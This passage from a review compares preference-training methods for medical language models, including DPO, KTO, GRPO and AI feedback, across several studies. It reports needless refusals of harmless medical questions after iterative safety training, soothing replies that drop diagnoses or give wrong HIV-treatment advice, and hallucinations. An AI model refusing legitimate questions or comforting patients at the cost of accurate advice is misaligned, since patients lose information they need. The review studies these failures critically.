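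In the summarization part of the study, GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, the older and weaker Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 graded the results. No clinicians were involved, so this part is closer to RLAIF than to training on clinicians' preferences. DPO raised the average grade by 0.13 points for Llama and 0.10 for Mistral. Both gains are statistically significant, but they may only mean that the models had learned to write more like GPT-4.

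The clinical reasoning result is the most convincing because the physicians who graded the answers agreed 97.2% of the time. It shows that DPO on correct and incorrect answers can make a small model more accurate than SFT alone does. Both models are weak by current standards, so the differences between training methods are more informative than the scores.

### A wider margin with little gain in accuracy

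In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used very similar pairs and got a much smaller gain. Their model has only 0.1 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as Llama 3 8B. They trained it with SFT on medical exam questions and research questions, then with DPO on pairs of one correct and one incorrect option.

DPO increased the average margin between right and wrong answers 5.2-fold, from 0.10 to 0.54, where the margin is the difference between the logarithms of the two answers' probabilities. A typical correct option went from 1.1 to 1.7 times as probable as a wrong one. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

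The two results are compatible because accuracy depends only on which option the model favours. Suppose a model favours the correct option by 0.5 on one question and the wrong option by 0.3 on another, for an average margin of 0.1. If training changes these preferences to 1.3 and 0.2, the average margin rises to 0.55, but the model still gets one question right and one wrong.

| Benchmark | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
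|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA (US licensing-style questions) | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| PubMedQA (questions about a supplied abstract) | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.7% | 32.4% |

The paper's text describes a slight fall on MMLU, but its tables show a rise of 2.7 points. On MedQA, even the DPO model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

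Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpens distinctions a model can already make and does not supply missing knowledge. That would help explain why Savage and colleagues saw gains of 7 and 8 points on similar questions, since their larger models had more medical knowledge to draw out. However, model size may not be the whole explanation, because the models in Savage and colleagues' study wrote free-text answers while MedLLM only ranked the options. The margin is a poor measure of progress because DPO training directly increases it. A developer who tracked only the margin would have seen a fivefold improvement.

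### Nine versions of DPO against matched SFT

A model that goes through SFT and then DPO gets more training than one that stops after SFT. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by giving both methods the same starting model and the same 10,000 examples. They tested nine versions of DPO on LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two medical models that take images as well as text.

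No one rated answers for these pairs either. The preferred answer usually came from the models' existing training data. To make the rejected answer, the researchers had GPT-4o insert errors into the preferred one, or had the model answer using a version of the image with added visual noise. Some versions kept the text the same and contrasted a clear image with a corrupted one.

| Accuracy on questions about images | LLaVA-Med | HuatuoGPT-Vision |
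|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 38.7% | 49.1% |
| SFT | 41.0% | 51.9% |
| Nine DPO versions | 39.0% to 42.0% | 49.6% to 53.2% |

All nine DPO versions beat the starting model, but only three did better than SFT on LLaVA-Med and only four on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Only one, in which GPT-4o had inserted the errors, beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. Much of the apparent benefit of preference training may therefore come from further training on good answers.

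The results for longer texts were inconsistent. On LLaVA-Med, the version with GPT-4o's errors raised the completeness of image captions from 9.1 to 12.2 out of 100 but lowered that of chest X-ray reports from 15.8 to 11.0. SFT lowered the completeness of the reports by about the same amount.

A physician and a medical student then checked 40 captions and 40 reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med for misread images. Their findings were more favourable to DPO.

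| Severe misreadings | Captions | X-ray reports |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| DPO with GPT-4o's errors | 50.0% | 57.5% |
| DPO designed for medical images (MMedPO) | 67.5% | 60.0% |

DPO probably reduced serious errors beyond what SFT achieved, because the drop from 85% to 50% of captions is too large to put down to chance, even with 40 images. The two methods had almost identical accuracy on short questions, however (41.3% and 41.0%). Many serious errors became minor ones, which rose from 7.5% to 30% of captions. That is still an improvement for patients, but a model that seriously misreads half its images is far from safe to use.

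Kim and colleagues then built preference pairs around the mistakes they had found. If the correct answer placed a finding in the right lung, the rejected answer placed it in the left but was otherwise identical. Other pairs changed the type of scan or the part of the body. Training LLaVA-Med on these pairs raised its accuracy to about 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions. Accuracy on questions about the type of image rose from 56.2% with SFT to 69.4%.

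This is good evidence that the content of the pairs matters more than small changes to the DPO formula. However, the SFT model was trained on the original examples, not the new selection, so some of the gain may come from choosing examples that mention the right features.

SFT also has more room for improvement than most comparisons allow. In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out a structured diagnostic argument. For a 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary SFT on these arguments gave an accuracy score of 30.1, and adding DPO raised it to 32.2. Teaching the same material in three stages with SFT alone gave 32.6. The researchers repeated this on four base models with much the same result. But the Qwen and Llama models of similar size never differed by more than 0.15 points on any score, which is surprisingly close for different model families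 and a reason for some caution.

### DPO's collapse in infertility care

The most detailed comparison is Liu and colleagues' infertility study, published in a journal in September 2026. They used OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, and 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu. Given a patient's age, hormone levels, scans and history, the model had to write out its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis, a treatment strategy, a regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose of the stimulating hormone.

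SFT taught the model to imitate the decisions in the hospital's charts and the reasoning GPT-4o had written to explain them. The researchers then trained copies of the SFT model with DPO or GRPO on 1,678 examples, chosen to include rare and confusing cases. For the fourth approach, they added treatment guidelines to the unchanged SFT model's prompt and told it to use them only if it was unsure. They tested all four approaches on the held-out records of 821 patients.

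| Measure | SFT | DPO | GRPO | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% | 90.83% |
| Treatment strategy | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% | 74.76% |
| Stimulation regimen | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% | 59.44% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% | 75.01% |
| Initial diagnosis, partial match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% | 87.21% |
| Initial diagnosis, exact match | 16.08% | 4.63% | 20.32% | 16.09% |
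| Average dose error (international units) | 43.88 | 45.12 | 44.94 | 48.38 |

DPO hardly changed most of the scores, but it more than halved the share of initial diagnoses that at least partly matched the chart. The average for the three multiple-choice decisions fell by only 0.65 points, so someone who looked only at that average might have missed the decline in diagnosis.

The researchers checked whether DPO had simply had too little training. More training made the model far worse.

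| Passes through the DPO data | Infertility type | Treatment strategy | Stimulation regimen | Dose error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.2% | 75.0% | 60.9% | 45.1 |
| 2 | 72.0% | 12.0% | 38.0% | 55.5 |
| Up to 10, with early stopping | 53.6% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 58.5 |

A program that recommended standard in vitro fertilisation (IVF) to everyone would have matched the chart for 59% of the test patients. The model matched it for only 12%, so it had lost much more than its ability to handle difficult cases, and it may often have failed to name a recognisable treatment at all. Early stopping did not prevent this. It halts training when the DPO loss on held-out pairs stops improving, yet it produced a worse model than two full passes did, so the loss was evidently a poor warning signal.

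This fits a known weakness of the DPO loss, which can fall even when the probabilities of both answers in a pair fall. The way Liu and colleagues built their pairs may have made this more likely. They always labeled the charted decision, with GPT-4o's reasoning, as preferred and the SFT model's own answer as rejected. In 300 of the 1,678 examples, the SFT model had already chosen the right strategy and regimen, so those pairs trained the model toward the correct decision in one answer and away from it in the other.

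Even when the rejected answer contained a mistake, the mistake was only a few words in a long text. DPO gives every word the same weight, so the training did not distinguish the wrong regimen from the rest of the answer, which was fine. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using targeted pairs that differed only in the mistake. Savage and colleagues mostly used answers of a few words, which may be one reason their models did not collapse.

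Kim and colleagues saw a milder decline. On LLaVA-Med, all nine DPO versions lost 2 to 7 points of accuracy between the third and fifth passes through the data, while SFT gained a point. Four of the nine included a term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability, which should protect against collapse, but these four still lost 2 to 4 points. On HuatuoGPT-Vision, accuracy changed little for most versions. The same method and number of passes can therefore reduce one model's accuracy while barely affecting another's.

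Reinforcement learning can fail in this way too. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in every configuration tried. On another model in the study, GRPO's answers overlapped more with the reference answers (0.168) than DPO's did (0.113). DPO's score is less certain because it comes from a single training run, while GRPO's is an average of three.

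### The specialists who preferred SFT

In the infertility study, GRPO had the best average automatic scores, but specialists preferred the answers from SFT. Liu and colleagues call this an "alignment paradox", meaning that training can improve a model's measured accuracy while making its answers less acceptable to clinicians. Both the gain in accuracy and the loss of acceptability need checking.

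GRPO was slightly more accurate than SFT, averaging 0.45 points higher on the three multiple-choice decisions. The largest difference among them, 2.7 points on treatment strategy, had a P value of .02, which rose to .12 after correction for multiple comparisons. Treatment strategy was also the only one of the four rewarded decisions that improved. Accuracy on infertility type stayed the same, and accuracy on regimen and dose fell slightly. The initial diagnosis improved without being rewarded, but an AI judge scored that part.

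The average also doesn't show that GRPO did better on some groups of patients and worse on others. It correctly identified 443 of the 483 patients whose charts listed standard IVF as the recommended treatment, compared with 418, but only 52 of the 96 due to have standard ICSI, compared with 61. In ICSI, an embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg, often because of problems with the sperm. Liu and colleagues suggest that the relevant information was harder to learn from because the records mentioned sperm tests only in free text. GRPO may also have learned to favour the most common treatment, since that is correct for most patients.

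For the clinical half of the claim, two reproductive medicine specialists, both co-authors of the study, reviewed 100 cases. They picked the best of the SFT answer, the GRPO answer and the charted plan without knowing which was which. To make all three look alike, the researchers had added reasoning to the charted plan, which GPT-4o drafted and specialists edited. The reviewers chose SFT in 51.2% of reviews, GRPO in 26.2% and the charted plan in 22.6%.

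Between the two models alone, SFT won 66.2% of the time, with an adjusted P value below .001. But one specialist preferred SFT in 77.5% of cases and the other in 54%, so the strong overall result comes mostly from one person's judgement. With only two reviewers, the result may not represent the preferences of specialists in general, despite the small P value.

They also scored each answer from 1 to 5. SFT averaged 4.17 for reasoning, compared with 4.08 for GRPO, and 4.21 for treatment feasibility, compared with 4.09. The 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues gave adjusted P values of .048 and .045 for these differences, just below the usual .05 threshold. In the journal version they are .07 and .06, so the paper describes the clinical findings as exploratory.

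Agreement between the two specialists was close to chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.05. Liu and colleagues correctly point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when most ratings are the same, and 62% of these were a 4. They also report an adjusted measure of 0.26, but it assumes that random raters would use all five scores equally, and these two almost never gave a 1 or a 2. The specialists gave identical scores 41% of the time, compared with about 46% if they had assigned the same overall mix of scores at random, so the scores contain very little shared judgement about which answers were better.

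The feasibility scores also depended little on whether the model's decisions matched the chart. SFT answers averaged 4.23 when the hormone dose matched exactly and 4.19 when it did not. GRPO answers averaged 4.07 and 4.10, respectively. The specialists may have judged plans by how coherent they sounded. They may also have considered several doses reasonable, which is often true in this field.

This complicates the whole comparison, because GRPO rewarded the model for matching charted decisions, and the specialists liked the charted plans least. Either the charted plans were an inferior target for GRPO, or the specialists' preferences were a poor guide to good treatment. Data on pregnancies and complications could help settle the question, but the study used neither. The reward also didn't depend on the reasoning, so GRPO gave the model no incentive to keep it clear. Rewards built from clinicians'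 written criteria can also cover reasoning.

However, GRPO had a slightly lower hallucination rate, though chance could explain the difference. The specialists re-examined all 67 reviews that had flagged a hallucination and judged the hallucination harmless in 55 (for example, an invented breast cyst) and potentially unsafe in 10. An answer with a potentially unsafe hallucination could still score highly for reasoning, so a single overall rating would have been a weak safety check.

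No specialist reviewed any DPO answers. The study is strong evidence that DPO can damage a model's diagnoses, but it cannot show whether clinicians would prefer a DPO model that had not collapsed.

Other studies don't suggest that reinforcement learning generally harms reasoning. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, three clinicians rated the models' reasoning on 50 cases. They gave GRPO 61.0 out of 100, ordinary SFT on expert-written explanations 54.5, and the three-stage version of SFT 71.0, although AI judges had scored the three-stage version about the same as GRPO. Clinicians again rated a model trained by imitation higher than its automatic scores would suggest, but this model had learned from more carefully structured examples than the ordinary SFT model.

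*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (2026) reports a case in which SFT made a model worse. The researchers trained three small models to identify diseases from radiology reports and measured how much of the relevant reasoning each model gave. On one set of reports, a Llama model's score fell from 0.17 to zero after SFT and rose to 0.65 after GRPO. Another model, Phi-3, scored about 0.71 on the same reports after SFT and gained nothing from GRPO.

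The conflict with the infertility study probably comes from differences in the SFT data. Liu and colleagues' SFT examples included full written reasoning, which GRPO could only preserve or erode. SFT on disease labels doesn't train a model to explain its answers, so GRPO could restore the reasoning that was missing.

### The computing cost

Savage and colleagues needed about two to four times as much computing time for DPO as for SFT. On one graphics processor (GPU), 1,000 training steps for text classification took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 minutes with DPO. For summaries, the same number of steps took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO.

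A rough count of the computation explains the ratio. If calculating an answer's probability takes 1 unit of computation, updating a model on that answer takes about 3. SFT updates the model on one answer per example, which takes 3 units. DPO updates it on two answers and also calculates both probabilities under the reference model, which takes 6 + 2 = 8 units, or 2.7 times as much. Since DPO usually starts from an SFT model, the total usually includes the computation for both stages.

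Zhan and colleagues report costs for GRPO as well, using a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | GPU-hours | Peak memory per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Basic SFT | 1.1 | 18 GB |
| Three-stage SFT | 3.4 | 21 GB |
| DPO | 2.6 | 68 GB |
| GRPO | 8.3 | 76 GB |

GRPO uses the most compute because the model writes new answers throughout training, eight for each case in this study. DPO's memory use may matter more to a hospital than its running time, because 68 GB requires an expensive GPU. For small models like these, though, training takes only a few hours on one or two machines. The difference in compute between SFT and DPO is negligible compared with the 632 hours that physicians spent on *ClinAlign*, so a developer who has clinicians' time available should choose between them based on quality.

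### No direct test of RLHF, DPO and RLAIF

Searches of preprints found no study that trained the same medical model with RLHF, DPO and RLAIF using the same clinician data, though one may exist elsewhere. In the studies described here, GRPO's reward came from answer keys, charts or automatic scoring, so comparing GRPO with DPO does not show how RLHF and DPO compare when both are trained on clinicians' judgements.

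*HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (2024) comes closest to a controlled comparison, training one medical model with PPO, with DPO and with RLOO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. For DPO, the model wrote five answers to each question, and an automatic verifier picked one correct and one incorrect answer. This is a reasonable test of the algorithms on questions with a known answer, but it cannot show how they handle disagreement among doctors or a judge who mistakes a convincing answer for a correct one.

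Outside medicine, researchers have compared the methods two at a time. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe an older experiment on summaries in which a model trained on AI feedback won 53% of comparisons with one trained on human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that carefully tuned PPO can beat DPO on harder preference data, especially when exploring new answers helps the model. Neither finding can be safely applied to medicine, where a patient with chest tightness can't check an answer against an original text the way a reader can check a summary.

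A direct test would need at least four trained models. Clinicians and an AI judge would label the same pairs of answers, and researchers would use each set of labels to train one model with DPO and another with a reward model and PPO. They could then measure the effect of the judge with the algorithm held fixed, and vice versa. A fifth model, with extra SFT on the preferred answers, would show how much of any gain came from further training alone. Clinicians who had not labelled the pairs would score the models' answers for accuracy and safety separately. The test questions would include some with a known correct answer and a tempting wrong one.

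## Experiments with AI feedback in place of clinicians

Few developers can get clinicians to label enough pairs of responses, so many use an AI model to supply the preferences. In experiments, this feedback has changed medical models quickly and sometimes drastically. The results depend on what the AI model has to decide, because some decisions need far more medical knowledge than others.

### How an AI model supplies preferences

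In the simplest setup, the AI model compares two answers and picks one, as GPT-4 did for Hippocrates. To choose well between the two replies about sumatriptan, the model must have learned the drug's risks and must not favor the more soothing reply for its tone.

Judging answers is easier for an AI model if the developer supplies a reference answer, such as the real doctor's diagnosis given to HuatuoGPT's judge. The model then only has to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference. Criteria written by clinicians can guide it similarly. Both approaches require a person to work out beforehand what a good answer contains.

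An AI model can also flag unsafe replies by judging whether the chatbot went along with a harmful request, and the developer then rewards refusals. This judgment takes little medical knowledge, but it doesn't test whether the medical content of a reply is true.

In other projects, such as PediatricsGPT, an AI model writes the answers and nobody compares them. The label then depends only on where each answer came from. If the answer marked as rejected gives the better advice, the pair trains the model to prefer the worse one.

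### Training on single answers with KTO

Unlike DPO, which trains on pairs of answers, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers, each marked good or bad. MedGo's developers could therefore have used KTO on their doctors' labels without turning them into pairs.

Write z for the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* sets out the loss, which takes this form if good and bad answers have equal weight:

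good answer: 1 − σ(β × (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − z))

bad answer: 1 − σ(β × (z − log(p(y)/p₀(y))))

Training makes good answers more probable than they were under the reference model, and bad answers less probable. The loss on a good answer falls below its starting value of 0.5 only if the logarithm of the ratio between its new and reference probabilities is greater than the drift z. Suppose β = 1 and a good answer has become twice as probable, so that the logarithm is 0.69. With no drift, its loss is 0.33. If z is also 0.69, the loss is still 0.5.

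In KTO, the curve σ flattens at both ends, so an answer that strongly contradicts what the model has already learned has little effect, whereas in DPO it has the strongest effect. KTO should therefore cope better with an occasional wrong label, but it offers no protection if the judge makes the same mistake throughout.

### Repeated safety training

In *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*, Nghiem, Panda and colleagues (2025) combined KTO and DPO in a loop intended for chatbots already in use. They trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: two Llama models, Mistral-7B, and Meditron-8B, which is a Llama model further trained on medical text.

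The prompts came from CARES, a benchmark of more than 18,000 artificial requests at four levels of harm. One harmless prompt asks what doctors consider before referring a patient to a specialist. A moderately harmful one asks how to falsify records to justify unnecessary prescriptions of controlled drugs. Each cycle has five steps.

1. The model answers about 8,200 training prompts.
2. A judge labels each reply as "accept", "caution" or "refuse". A cautious reply does not refuse, but it stays balanced or avoids endorsing anything harmful.
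3. The label and the prompt's harm level determine a score. On a harmless prompt, only a direct answer earns the point. On a severely harmful one, only a refusal does. A cautious reply earns full marks on mildly harmful prompts and half marks on moderately harmful ones.
4. KTO trains the model on the single replies, counting full marks as good and anything less as bad. DPO then trains the resulting model further. Since there is only one reply per prompt, the original model writes the other half of each pair to order, for instance by complying where the first reply refused. The judge checks these replies, and the researchers discard any that don't show the intended behaviour.
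5. The judge scores the KTO version and the DPO version on 1,000 other prompts, and the better one starts the next cycle. The safety score counts for 60% of this decision, and the share of harmless prompts that the model answers directly counts for 40%.

With Meditron acting as its own judge, its safety score rose 42% after one cycle, from 0.57 to 0.81. Over the same cycle, the share of harmless prompts that it refused or answered cautiously rose from 17% to 79%.

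The safety score mostly reflects how a model handles harmful prompts, which make up about 78% of the test. A program that refused everything would score about 0.78, only slightly less than the trained Meditron. On harmful prompts, Meditron's share of the available credit rose from about half to about 97%, but the model also stopped giving direct answers to most people with legitimate questions.

The other models changed much less in one cycle. Llama-8B's safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.71, Llama-3B's from 0.62 to 0.67 and Mistral's from 0.56 to 0.60, while Mistral's needless refusals rose from 17% to 23%. (As in the paper, "needless refusals" here include cautious replies to harmless prompts.)

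Four more cycles partly reversed the harm to Meditron. On the validation prompts, where OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini labelled the replies, the DPO version's needless refusals fell from 78% after the first cycle to 53% after the fifth, and its safety score rose slightly from 0.78 to 0.82. The paper's tables show this decline in refusals, although its text describes them as escalating. Of the self-judged models, Llama-3B best balanced the two measures, with a safety score of 0.81 and 22% needless refusals after five cycles.

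Nghiem and colleagues also report that KTO generally beat DPO, but the DPO version won 23 of the 40 cycles they ran with different models and judges under their own selection rule. Neither result is a fair comparison of the two methods, because many cycles were nearly tied and each DPO version had received the KTO training first.

The DPO step could make a model much stricter. In one run with Llama-3B as the judge, it raised Meditron's safety score from 0.69 to 0.75 and its needless refusals from 19% to 49%. The researchers rejected that version under a selection rule that gave safety 60% of the weight, but they would have selected it if the weight had been 80%. People have to set this weight by judging what patients and clinics can tolerate, because no training method can determine it.

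### The judge's effect on refusals

Llama-3B agreed with GPT-4o-mini fairly well before any training, with a kappa of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.37 for the other three models. The researchers therefore also tried it as a judge for Meditron and Mistral, both as it was and after training on 4,000 of GPT-4o-mini's labels. The table shows the version of Meditron that each judge selected using the validation prompts.

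| Judge during training | Needless refusals, by that judge | Needless refusals, by GPT-4o-mini | Safety score, by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron itself | 41% | 53% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3B | 26% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Llama-3B trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 46% | 0.71 |

The specially trained judge did worst at detecting needless refusals. It missed most of those that GPT-4o-mini found, although it had matched GPT-4o-mini on 86% of held-out labels. That average could hide poor performance on harmless prompts, which make up only about a fifth of the data. The judge had also learned from replies that the models wrote before their safety training, and Meditron's replies changed a great deal afterwards. A developer relying on this judge would have believed that Meditron rarely refused needlessly.

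The same judge was more useful for Mistral, which had been too permissive. Five cycles brought Mistral's safety score to about 0.80, compared with 0.62 when it judged itself. Needless refusals rose from about 17% to 32%, and the judge again flagged fewer than half of them. Llama-8B was too cautious when it judged itself. By the fifth cycle, its needless refusals were at about 75% with its own labels, compared with about 25% with GPT-4o-mini's.

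All of these figures are based on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. The researchers labelled 200 replies themselves and their labels agreed well with the model's (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.81). They were checking whether a reply complied, hedged or refused, which is much easier to judge than whether its medical advice is sound. Suppose the chatbot told the patient with chest tightness that sumatriptan never affects the heart. Her question is harmless and the reply is direct, so this false answer would get full marks. The experiment is good evidence that AI feedback can teach a model to refuse improper requests, but the researchers did not test whether the model's advice to patients became any safer.

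### Learning to reason from a stronger model

Researchers can also use AI feedback to target accuracy. In *Gaokerena*, Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026) developed two Persian medical models from Aya-Expanse, an open multilingual model with 8 billion parameters. They trained Gaokerena-V on about 57 million tokens of medical articles and doctors' answers. They trained Gaokerena-R to reason through exam questions, using DPO on preference pairs that a much stronger model helped create.

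For Gaokerena-R, the researchers had Aya-Expanse answer machine-translated multiple-choice questions and used its wrong answers as the rejected responses in about 11,000 preference pairs. In about 95% of the pairs, a DeepSeek reasoning model wrote the preferred answer after being shown the correct option and told to explain step by step why it was right. In the rest, the DeepSeek model described Aya-Expanse's mistake without revealing the solution, and Aya-Expanse's successful second attempt became the preferred answer. The exam's answer key determined which answers were correct, so the method relied on the stronger model's ability to explain medicine, not on its preferences.

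The paper reports that accuracy on a Persian translation of the medical MMLU questions rose from 46.64% to 52.98%, but the two figures come from different ways of answering.

| Test and way of answering | Aya-Expanse | Gaokerena-V | Gaokerena-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical MMLU, one direct answer | 46.64% | 49.31% | 46.28% |
| Medical MMLU, vote over five reasoned answers | Not reported | Not reported | 52.98% |
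| Iranian medical exam, one direct answer | 34.52% | 38.69% | 35.11% |
| Iranian medical exam, vote over five reasoned answers | Not reported | Not reported | 46.42% |

When each model gave one direct answer, Gaokerena-R did no better than Aya-Expanse, the model it was trained from. It did better only when it reasoned through each question step by step five times and the researchers took the option chosen at least three times. They used Aya-Expanse to settle questions where no option got three votes. Voting often improves accuracy without any training, so without results for Aya-Expanse using the same reasoning and voting, we can't tell how much of the 6.3-point gain came from the preference pairs.

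Some of the gain may well be due to training, because Gaokerena-R also led on a measure that involves no vote: how often at least one of up to three sampled answers was correct. But the extra accuracy requires more time, since a vote takes more than three minutes per question and a direct answer takes about ten seconds.

Gaokerena-R reasoned better than Gaokerena-V on exams but did not make fewer false statements. Another DeepSeek model checked tens of thousands of claims in the two models' answers to 1,600 medical questions. It marked 18.0% of Gaokerena-R's claims as hallucinated and 17.7% of Gaokerena-V's. The checker comes from the same company as Gaokerena-R's teacher, so it may have missed errors that Gaokerena-R learned from that teacher. Ghassabi and colleagues consider neither model good enough for clinical use.

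### Better feedback or a better teacher

Experiments outside medicine in 2023 and 2024, such as the summarization experiment that Srivastava and Aggarwal describe, suggested that AI feedback could match human feedback. One objection is that the AI judge is often stronger than the model being trained. Some of the judge's knowledge reaches the weaker model through the labels, and the weaker model might have learned just as much by imitating the judge's answers.

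The objection applies even more to Gaokerena-R, because the stronger model wrote nearly all of the preferred answers. SFT on those answers would have been the natural test, but the researchers didn't try it.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Med-RewardBench* while training an AI judge for questions about medical images. Their starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, agreed with physicians on 52.2% of choices between two answers. Agreement rose to 57.5% after SFT on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers, but only to 54.9% after DPO with the large model's answers as preferred and a 2-billion-parameter model's as rejected. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the weak model's answers helped the judge beyond what it could learn by imitating the large model.

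The objection hardly matters to a developer who only wants to pass on a stronger model's knowledge, since SFT is cheaper and may work as well. It matters more to anyone using these experiments to decide whether AI judges can replace doctors. A judge with less medical knowledge than a doctor can still greatly improve a weak model, but it may not improve a model that is already as good as the judge.

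### Training towards comfort and away from doctors' replies

In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort*, the researchers thought doctors' replies on an internet health service were too brief and unemotional. They used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 50,000 exchanges so that the patient expressed fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor offered comfort while keeping the medical information. For DPO, they treated the rewritten replies as preferred and the doctors' originals as rejected.

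The researchers trained copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using SFT, DPO or KTO. Another AI model scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the replies were. The researchers measured medical knowledge with BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of words in a reply that also occur in the doctor's original reply.

| Version of the model | Average emotion score | Word overlap with the doctor's reply |
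|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Original, with an instruction to show empathy | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| SFT on the rewrites | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 |

DPO produced the most comforting answers, but they kept less of the doctors' wording than answers from SFT or KTO. This is partly because both answers in a pair contained much the same medical information, so DPO could mainly learn the difference in tone. DPO also made the model less likely to use the doctor's phrases, including those that stated the diagnosis or the recommended treatment.

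An instruction alone, without training, raised comfort by 0.10, most of the 0.13 gain from DPO. Word overlap is also a poor measure of medical knowledge. It rises when a model writes shorter replies with fewer unmatched words, and a reply that reverses the doctor's advice can use nearly all the same words. The doubling of overlap after training is therefore weak evidence that training improved the model's medical knowledge.

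The paper's examples show more clearly that patients might lose information about possible causes and tests. One patient had burning and tingling in the feet and asked whether a test could show if the nerves were dead or only damaged. The SFT model suggested a nerve problem as the cause and proposed a neurologist visit, a spine scan and two possible drugs. The DPO model told the patient not to worry and proposed an appointment, but it named no cause or test.

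Another patient feared HIV infection after a condom broke, despite several negative tests over the following three months. The DPO model offered plenty of encouragement and then said it would prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce the risk, but this treatment has to start within about three days of exposure to prevent infection. The SFT and KTO models also made mistakes, including an unsupported diagnosis of a skin infection. The word-overlap scores do not reflect any of these errors.

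For the patient with chest tightness, always choosing the more soothing reply would mean choosing the dangerous advice to rest at home.

### Fixed rules in place of an AI model's opinion

A simple program can detect some medical errors without AI judgement because they break a known rule. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) used such rules in *Syndrome, Synergy, and Safety* to train models that write prescriptions in traditional Chinese medicine. This tradition forbids combining certain herbs, such as liquorice and the root *gan sui*, and the researchers treat these prohibitions as pharmacological facts.

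The researchers wrote a checker that starts each prescription at a score of 1. It subtracts 0.5 or 0.3 for a forbidden pair of herbs, depending on the list the pair comes from, and 0.1 for a highly toxic herb. It also recognises alternative names for the same herb. For DPO, the preferred answers were about 37,000 prescriptions that passed both the checker and human review. Each rejected answer was the same prescription with a forbidden herb added. The two answers therefore differ only in the error, much like the targeted pairs that Kim and colleagues built for medical images.

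The team then tested ten models on 53 prompts designed to provoke violations. The violation rate fell in nine of them after the DPO stage, most notably from 11.5% to 3.8% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Gemma-2-9B it rose from 13.2% to 18.9%, a difference of about three prompts that could be due to chance. The average across all ten models fell from 29.5% to 25.8%.

This result is disappointing, given that the labels are never wrong about the rule. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learned to avoid the obvious violations in their training pairs but did not learn the general principle. The DPO stage also gave the models extra training, so even the modest improvement may not be due to the rules. Gemma-2-9B had improved much more in an earlier stage, when it learned to write out its reasoning with an explicit safety check and its violations dropped from 34.0% to 9.4%.

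A program that checks every finished prescription would catch all the violations on its list, and the authors acknowledge that this is simpler and more reliable than training. Neither approach covers dangers outside the list. The program cannot check whether a herb suits the patient's condition. In ordinary medicine, a rule could stop a chatbot from recommending sumatriptan to anyone with recorded heart disease, but it would not protect a patient whose heart disease is undiagnosed.

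### How closely AI judges match physicians

When no rule or answer key covers a question, AI feedback depends on the judge model's own medical judgment. *Med-RewardBench* tests that judgment with choices between two answers, the format that preference training most often uses. Each of its 1,026 cases has a medical image, a question and replies from two different models. Three general practitioners chose the better reply on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality, and 32 AI models then did the same task.

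The best model, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the physicians 68.9% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. An open Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reached 65.3%. Models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, so medical training had not made them good judges. GPT-4o, which several teams have used to write or grade training answers, scored 52.1% overall according to the paper's table. The average of its scores for the 13 parts of the body is 56%, so one of the two figures is probably wrong, but neither is much better than guessing.

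It is hard to know what score a good judge should reach. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three physicians agreed on every answer in a sample of uncertain cases, but this must happen when three people choose between two answers. In *ClinAlign*, two physicians agreed on about 70% of text-only pairs. If doctors agree no more often on these images, o1 was already close to the practical limit. Ding and colleagues also chose questions that were difficult for small models, and today's models are much stronger than any of the 32.

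AI judges did far better when the answers were short and they had a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five AI models answered them, usually in a word or a short phrase. Ten physicians and nine AI judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. Both groups could see the flashcard's answer.

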